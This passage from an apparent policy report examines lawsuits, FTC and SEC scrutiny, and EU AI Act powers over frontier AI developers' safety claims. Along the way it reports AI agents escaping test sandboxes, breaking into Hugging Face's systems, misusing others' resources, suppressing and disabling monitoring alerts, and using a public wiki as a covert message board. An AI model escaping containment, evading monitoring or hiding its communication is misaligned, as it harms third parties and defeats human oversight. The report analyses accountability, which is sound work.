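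This argument is weaker for frontier AI laws than for many others, because the three existing laws are similar. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three also let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, this applies to incident reporting. A developer that chooses a federal standard must tell the state, and a breach of that standard then counts as a breach of SB 53. California can therefore keep enforcing the duty without making companies report incidents twice.

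The state laws may become less similar. On the first day of their new session in December, California legislators introduced bills on AI that improves itself and on independent oversight of frontier developers. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of these proposals.

If Congress passed the draft unchanged, developers' safety frameworks could stop being enforceable under state law for three years. The effect would depend on whether the federal framework included equivalent duties and an agency willing to enforce them. States could presumably still use their general laws against deception, since those apply to all businesses and don't specifically regulate AI development.

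## Lawsuits and inquiries that treat safety claims as possible deception

General laws against deception are much older than SB 53, and officials can use them against a developer without an AI statute. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits from California, Florida and several other states, and the FTC had demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The suits are at an early stage, so most of the factual claims in them are still unproven.

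### What makes a safety claim deceptive

Under the FTC's test, a misleading claim is deceptive only if it matters to consumers' decisions. The agency judges the claim from the viewpoint of the people the company is addressing. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, the agency considers how parents would understand that. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Florida's statute tells courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the federal law. California's attorney general has to show that a practice is likely to deceive members of the public, but doesn't have to prove intent or loss.

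Falsity is usually harder to prove, and the difficulty depends on the wording. The statements in this table are invented.

| Statement by a developer | Evidence that could show it was false |
|---|---|
| "We tested this model without internet access" | Network records from the tests |
| "Staff watched every test" | Work schedules, monitoring logs and testimony |
| "Our monitoring is robust" | The same records, plus experts who may disagree about what "robust" means |
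| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Probably none |

Judges call statements like the last one "puffery" and assume that no reasonable person relies on them, which gives companies another reason to prefer vague promises. But a company that calls its monitoring robust while knowing that nobody reads the alerts could still lose, because readers would assume that someone does. Half-truths can also be deceptive, such as a developer's announcement that it "found and fixed three" problems when it found ten.

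A company can be sued for false advertising over statements it makes outside advertisements. In the 1990s, Nike answered criticism of working conditions at its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that they were part of a public debate and so had full free-speech protection. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three, because the company had made factual statements about its own operations to people who might buy its products. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A developer's blog post about how it contains its test models seems fairly similar, though a developer could argue that few customers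 read such posts before buying.

### Earlier cases about exaggerated AI

Before 2026, federal cases mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used machine learning to analyse clients' personal data and choose investments. According to the SEC, it had no such system, and it kept making the claim after admitting this to the agency's examiners. Delphia paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

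The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of online business schemes that promised customers large earnings with the help of AI. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and that it had no lawyers of its own. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

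These cases were comparatively easy because the agencies only needed to show that a system didn't exist or that a company hadn't run a test. The same approach would work against a developer that advertised safety tests it never ran, but less well against one that ran the tests and interpreted the results too generously. The penalties would also matter little to a frontier developer, since the largest of the three was $225,000.

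### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

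Only part of the state's case depends on what OpenAI said. If OpenAI's tests endanger the public, they could be a nuisance even if the company described them accurately. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional cases such as blocked roads and pollution, so the nuisance claim may be harder to win. Losing it would not settle whether OpenAI misled anyone.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards at every stage of development. OpenAI allegedly said these included robust monitoring and "sandboxes", isolated test environments strong enough to stop a model from doing damage outside them. It also allegedly said that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experimental tests.

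The complaint alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from models during testing, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its sandboxes were inadequate. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

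Even a careful company can have an accident, so the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about its sandboxes. The alleged breaches of internal policy could be more damaging. If a policy required staff to watch certain tests and nobody did, OpenAI's claim of constant oversight was false when the company made it, however good the sandbox was. Emails and logs could show whether anyone was watching, without any agreement about how to measure a model's safety. OpenAI's late discovery of the attack is also evidence about its monitoring, but the state still has to show exactly what OpenAI had promised.

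Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That disclosure could be a misleading half-truth if OpenAI let readers think it knew of no others. But the two figures might be based on different definitions or periods, and OpenAI may have discovered some incidents after it published the lower one. The totals also may not reflect severity, since an agent that briefly reached a website and one that broke into a government database might each count as one incident.

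Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI might reply that 47 days is a short time to produce confidential records about hundreds of agents. The lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to get evidence. It can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and can question employees under oath.

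OpenAI disputes the accusation of secrecy. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident. Pusateri said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

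Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. In September, Bonta said the state was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. Incidents at other companies are a reason to investigate those companies too, but they wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it made false claims about its own tests.

### What California could win

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The state seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

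The total therefore depends on what a court counts as a violation, and it could be large even though the amount per violation is low. The two defendants together would owe $250,000 if the court counted 50 misleading statements, but $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who saw one of them. Judges can set a lower amount per violation, and they have counted violations in different ways. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

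A court order could matter more than the money. A judge might require OpenAI to keep test models off the internet and to let an outside expert check that it does. OpenAI would then have a specific legal duty, and a breach would be much easier to prove than the current allegations. But the judge would have to specify the safeguards carefully.

### Why the caption doesn't cite SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but not SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, most likely because SB 53 fits these facts poorly. The state had already said that the July break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law's ban on false statements might not cover a claim about the security of a sandbox, because such a claim may concern neither catastrophic risk nor OpenAI's published framework. The internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may also fall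 outside that framework.

Another likely reason is that SB 53 provides for penalties, whereas the state mainly wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

The state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law. The caption therefore doesn't mean that Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53, and it doesn't resolve the Midas Project's complaints about missing safeguards and risk tiers.

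Bonta could also have cited California's separate false-advertising law. In *People v. Hyundai*, the state sued under both laws and sought penalties under each. But the false-advertising law covers statements that help sell something, and OpenAI's experimental models were not for sale, so the broader law is a more natural fit for claims about research.

### Florida's suit and the FTC's demands

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over its public chatbot, ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it was dangerous. It also links ChatGPT to suicides and mass shootings and accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper parental oversight.

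PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants damages, changes to OpenAI's conduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, those penalties apply to "willful" violations, but the state only has to show that the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

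The audience is easier to identify in Florida's case than in California's. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers may let a child use it for that reason. It is less obvious that people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates experimental models. But "safe" is much vaguer than "under constant oversight", and Florida will have to explain how safe a reasonable parent would expect a chatbot to be.

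Some of Florida's evidence has little to do with that question. The state cites a study by broadcasters in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. That supports its allegation that OpenAI's advertisements exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability and failed to mention its mistakes. But the study covered several chatbots, and wrong answers about the news don't show that a product endangers children. The complaint also cites Altman's description of ChatGPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a court might consider puffery.

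Florida is also suing Altman personally, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and himself decided which features to release. If the state won, Altman would bear some of the cost of those decisions, instead of only the shareholders. That could affect what executives at other companies are willing to say or approve.

OpenAI responded that it keeps improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct users to real-world help (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Such improvements would help OpenAI argue that it takes the danger seriously, but they wouldn't show that its earlier assurances were accurate.

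The FTC has not gone as far as either state. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had opened an inquiry in the summer and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the FTC had also sent demands to people at other AI companies. These demands are not accusations, and the inquiry may end without a case.

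If the FTC did sue, it could compare a company's public statements with its internal records and seek a nationwide order. It generally couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, as the Workado case showed. Even so, Axios reports that Anthropic warned an inquiry could bring significant expense and changes to how it designs its models.

### When the audience is investors

Anthropic gave that warning while preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Before such a sale, a company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the SEC. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, notes that Anthropic's filing covered the FTC inquiry, the company's potential liability for AI agents and models that had escaped testing.

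The filing also contained a claim about Anthropic's safety policy. One threshold in the policy covers AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress in one year that would have taken two years at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the relevant passage.

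| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

According to a document published the day before the last of these, Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so anyone who relied on those pages instead of reading the S-1 carefully could have missed the news.

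Outside scrutiny, as well as securities law, may have contributed to the disclosure. On 5 November, between the last two versions, the evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling in the policy. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

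Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave investors relying largely on Anthropic's word and METR's summary.

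The SEC doesn't verify the claim for investors either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff review such filings and can ask for changes, but they don't examine a company's models.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue for compensation if the registration statement contained a material false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors are also liable unless they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing.

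Investors could claim very large sums over a false safety statement. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose such a statement came to light and the price fell to $73. If investors still held all those shares, they could claim up to $9.8 billion, which is 9,800 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

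Section 11 covers only losses below the offering price. Someone who paid $97.17 at the end of the first day and saw the price fall to $85 would recover nothing under it. That investor would have to sue under the general rule against securities fraud and prove that Anthropic had lied or been reckless.

Anthropic's statement about the threshold would be hard to challenge, because it is partly an opinion about models that don't exist yet. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. So Anthropic would probably be safe if its honest forecasts showed a doubling that never came, but it would risk liability if they had shown no doubling.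 Congress has given companies extra protection for some forecasts, but not for those in an initial public offering.

Investors' interests also differ from the public's. An investor might welcome faster AI progress because it could mean better products. If Anthropic had understated a danger to outsiders and the share price never fell, investors would have no loss to claim for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law is largely concerned with risks to investors. It can require a company to tell shareholders that an accident might ruin it, but they may decide that the possible profits are worth the risk.

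Anthropic's later safety statements can also affect its share price. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases such a model, but they can't easily see how it uses new models internally. If it knowingly misled the market about that internal use, it could face a fraud claim.

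### The drawbacks of relying on lawsuits

Lawsuits tend to come late. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, but the state announced its investigation only in September, after the break-in. Deception law doesn't require officials to wait for harm. The FTC could challenge a developer's safety claim for lacking evidence, as it did with Workado's accuracy claim. But officials first have to learn that a claim might be false, and often they learn this only from an accident, an employee or an outside test.

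Enforcement also depends on who is in office. One of the five Operation AI Comply cases was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Officials can also be too eager to act. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could attract "disproportionate regulatory action". Having many possible enforcers, including a Democratic attorney general in California and a Republican one in Florida, reduces the risk that nobody will act, but increases the risk that several will pursue the same company while ignoring its competitors.

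A more serious worry is that lawsuits will discourage companies from admitting problems. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise against publishing such findings.

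In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and other non-profit organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote executives' warnings that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Private plaintiffs under this California law, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property, so the organisations may have trouble getting their case heard. But if they succeed, a company could suffer for having described a danger honestly.

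Candour is still a good defence against a charge of deception. If OpenAI had published all 80 or so incidents, the state could not accuse it of hiding most of them. Anthropic's investors would struggle to argue that nobody had warned them, since Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Honest warnings are riskier for a company in a nuisance case, because they can show that it knew about the harm it might cause.

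Nike's case is some evidence that the fear of lawsuits can silence a company. After the California Supreme Court's ruling in 2002, Nike stopped publishing its reports on corporate responsibility. It resumed in 2005, after settling the case, with a report that named hundreds of its suppliers' factories. Nike may have stopped partly to protest the ruling. Its reports were also voluntary, and a company can't stop making disclosures that a law such as SB 53 requires, or leave material risks out of an S-1.

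Companies can be guarded even in warnings the law requires. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Lawyers write such documents to protect the company, so the documents can list many risks with little indication of which ones its managers worry about.

Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of reporting accidents without excusing false claims. In aviation, US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although people can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's incident reports out of some lawsuits while letting officials use them to prove that the developer had lied to the public.

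## What the European Union can demand and what it has asked for

California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, and has gone to court over it. The European Commission could fine a developer for an incomplete answer without suing it first. The Commission can also examine a model directly under the EU's AI Act, so it doesn't have to rely on the documents a company provides.

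The Commission's AI Office has enforcement powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026.

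Every provider has documentation and copyright duties and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and secure their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control as examples of such risks.

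### How the Commission can test a claim

Suppose a developer with a model on the EU market tells the Commission that its test environments cannot reach the internet. The table shows how the Commission could use each of its main powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission may do | Possible use in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for network records and a list of past escapes |
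| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | Test whether the model can break out of a similar environment |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require stronger isolation, or keep the model off the EU market |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine the developer for inadequate precautions or for a false answer |

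The European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents leave it unsure whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access the Commission can demand. This may include the model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while using it. Testers can get all the access that the company's own employees have, and more if they need it.

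The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. This prevents the developer from studying the tests to prepare for the next round, although the model might still recognise that it is being tested. The Commission appoints any outside experts, which avoids the arrangement in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. It must also consider whether the experts have worked under contract for the developer or another provider in the previous 12 months.

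Before ordering changes, the Commission normally talks to the company, which can offer commitments. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can make these commitments binding. A company's voluntary promise to isolate test models could therefore become legally enforceable. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, even before it opens formal proceedings.

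A recall would apply only in the EU, so a developer could keep running the same model on its own computers in California. A recall would therefore do little about dangers that come from internal testing. The possible fine is harder to avoid because it depends on worldwide turnover.

### The price of a false answer

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules. The maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access to a model as a separate ground for a fine.

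A false answer may be much easier to prove than a failure to reduce risk. If a developer reports 10 escapes and its own logs record 30, the Commission doesn't have to show that any escape was dangerous or that the developer's safeguards were poor. The developer couldn't excuse the error by saying that nobody had looked at the logs, because negligence is enough. For a claim that no test can settle, such as one about hidden objectives, the Commission could still check whether the developer had reported all its results.

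Employees may be the first to notice a false answer, and the AI Office has opened a secure channel where people who work with model providers can report violations.

It is less clear what happens in practice to a company that doesn't answer at all. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would first send a second request, and that a company would risk a fine if it ignored that one. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which fits this account, because in EU competition law a company can decline a "simple" request without risking a fine, though it can't give a false answer.

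These rules protect the Commission from false statements more than they protect the public. The Commission has to keep business secrets confidential, so customers may never learn what a developer told it. A company could give the Commission an accurate count of its models' escapes while publishing a blog post that implied there had been none. EU consumer law forbids misleading marketing, but national authorities, rather than the Commission, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's better information would help the public mainly if it led to an order, a fine or a published finding.

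### A voluntary code with legal consequences

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. Independent experts filled in much of the detail in a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

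A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework with measurable risk levels and to send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. It must usually also let independent evaluators test the model. It has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with 15 days for most critical incidents under California's SB 53.

The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assign each model a tier for essentially the same four risks. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI never published the tiers could therefore matter to regulators in the EU as well as in California, but OpenAI may have reported them confidentially to the AI Office.

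Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it is obeying the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories are following the code. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

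A company that breaks the code does not automatically break the Act. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed to meet one of the Act's duties before fining it for a breach. But the company would have lost its simplest defence, which is that it followed the code. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

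California's approach is stricter in one respect, since a large developer there breaks the law if it departs from its own framework. But the developer can rewrite that framework on its own, which it can't do with the European code. A developer that signed the code can withdraw at any time, but it would still have to meet the Act's duties. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, neither European nor Californian law required it to pause.

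The AI Office also said it would not necessarily treat a company as having broken the code if it hadn't carried out every measure immediately after signing. That leniency was reasonable in 2025, when the code was only weeks old and some security measures would take time to build, but a company has less of an excuse for unfinished measures a year later.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

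Mistral signed the code, but by summer 2026 it still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires a company to give its framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only in some circumstances.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. On 26 August, Euractiv reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

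News reports differ on who received the requests, partly because there were two groups of recipients. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, while only some developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

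The safety requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On 11 September, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, did not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, saying only that the Commission was in close contact with both. By 12 October, Virkkunen had named both companies and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission's public statements don't make clear whether the two American companies received their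 first requests in August or later, but Bloomberg's sources say it was in October.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. The ability to send formal requests is a practical advantage over a purely voluntary system, in which a company can decide when it has disclosed enough.

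In November, the Commission sent the two companies additional questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. California is pursuing similar questions in its lawsuit, so OpenAI would take a considerable risk by giving the two governments different figures without explaining why.

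By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or formal finding against a provider under these powers. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

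Even if the Commission opened investigations, a fine would take time. The Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and let the company see the evidence. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and steps in an investigation can restart that period. The company could then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. Regnier said in September that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". The Commission's demands for evidence support that claim, but it has not yet shown that it will penalize anyone.

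### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. Scannell thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say an escape puts an agent into service. An anonymous Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. The Commission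 compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't address Scannell's point about the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying the model for distribution or use as part of its business. A model that breaks into another company's computers has affected that company, but nobody has supplied the model to anyone.

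The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the developer's precautions. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the developer later sold the escaped model in the EU, and weakest if it deleted the model without releasing it.

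A model used only inside the company that developed it may also count as being on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen if the provider builds the model into an AI system that it puts into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased model to write its software might therefore have duties under the Act, while one that only tested the model might not. Use and testing could be hard to tell apart in a company whose models help to test other models.

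Timing may be a further obstacle to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed their incidents by the end of July, a few days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Act's duties already applied, but the companies could argue that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. A fine for a false answer to a request in October wouldn't raise that problem. The companies might still dispute whether the Commission was entitled to ask about the tests, and only a court could settle that.

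### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before its powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If ten companies provided models with systemic risk, the unit would have about four people for each company, and some of their time would go to guidance and international meetings. That could be enough to read documents and pursue a few suspicious answers, but probably not to repeat most of a developer's tests.

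In June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the AI Office. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the EU is still building up its capacity to evaluate models and aims to have the additional capacity working by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

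In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other organisations argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Officials have the legal power to ask for this evidence, so the organisations are in effect asking for enough staff and equipment to use that power.

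The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company blog post. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If so, the date OpenAI reported the incident could help show whether it had met its duty to report without undue delay.

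Members of the Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. A request for information can uncover an incident that a company knows about but has not reported, but not one that the company has failed to notice. OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face incident for days.

National governments have been slower to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. These delays have little direct effect on how frontier models are supervised, because the Commission is responsible for that. They matter more for products that other companies build on those models, because national authorities usually supervise the products. In one of the slower countries, nobody might be checking what a company claims about its hiring tool,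 even if the AI Office knows a great deal about the model the tool uses.
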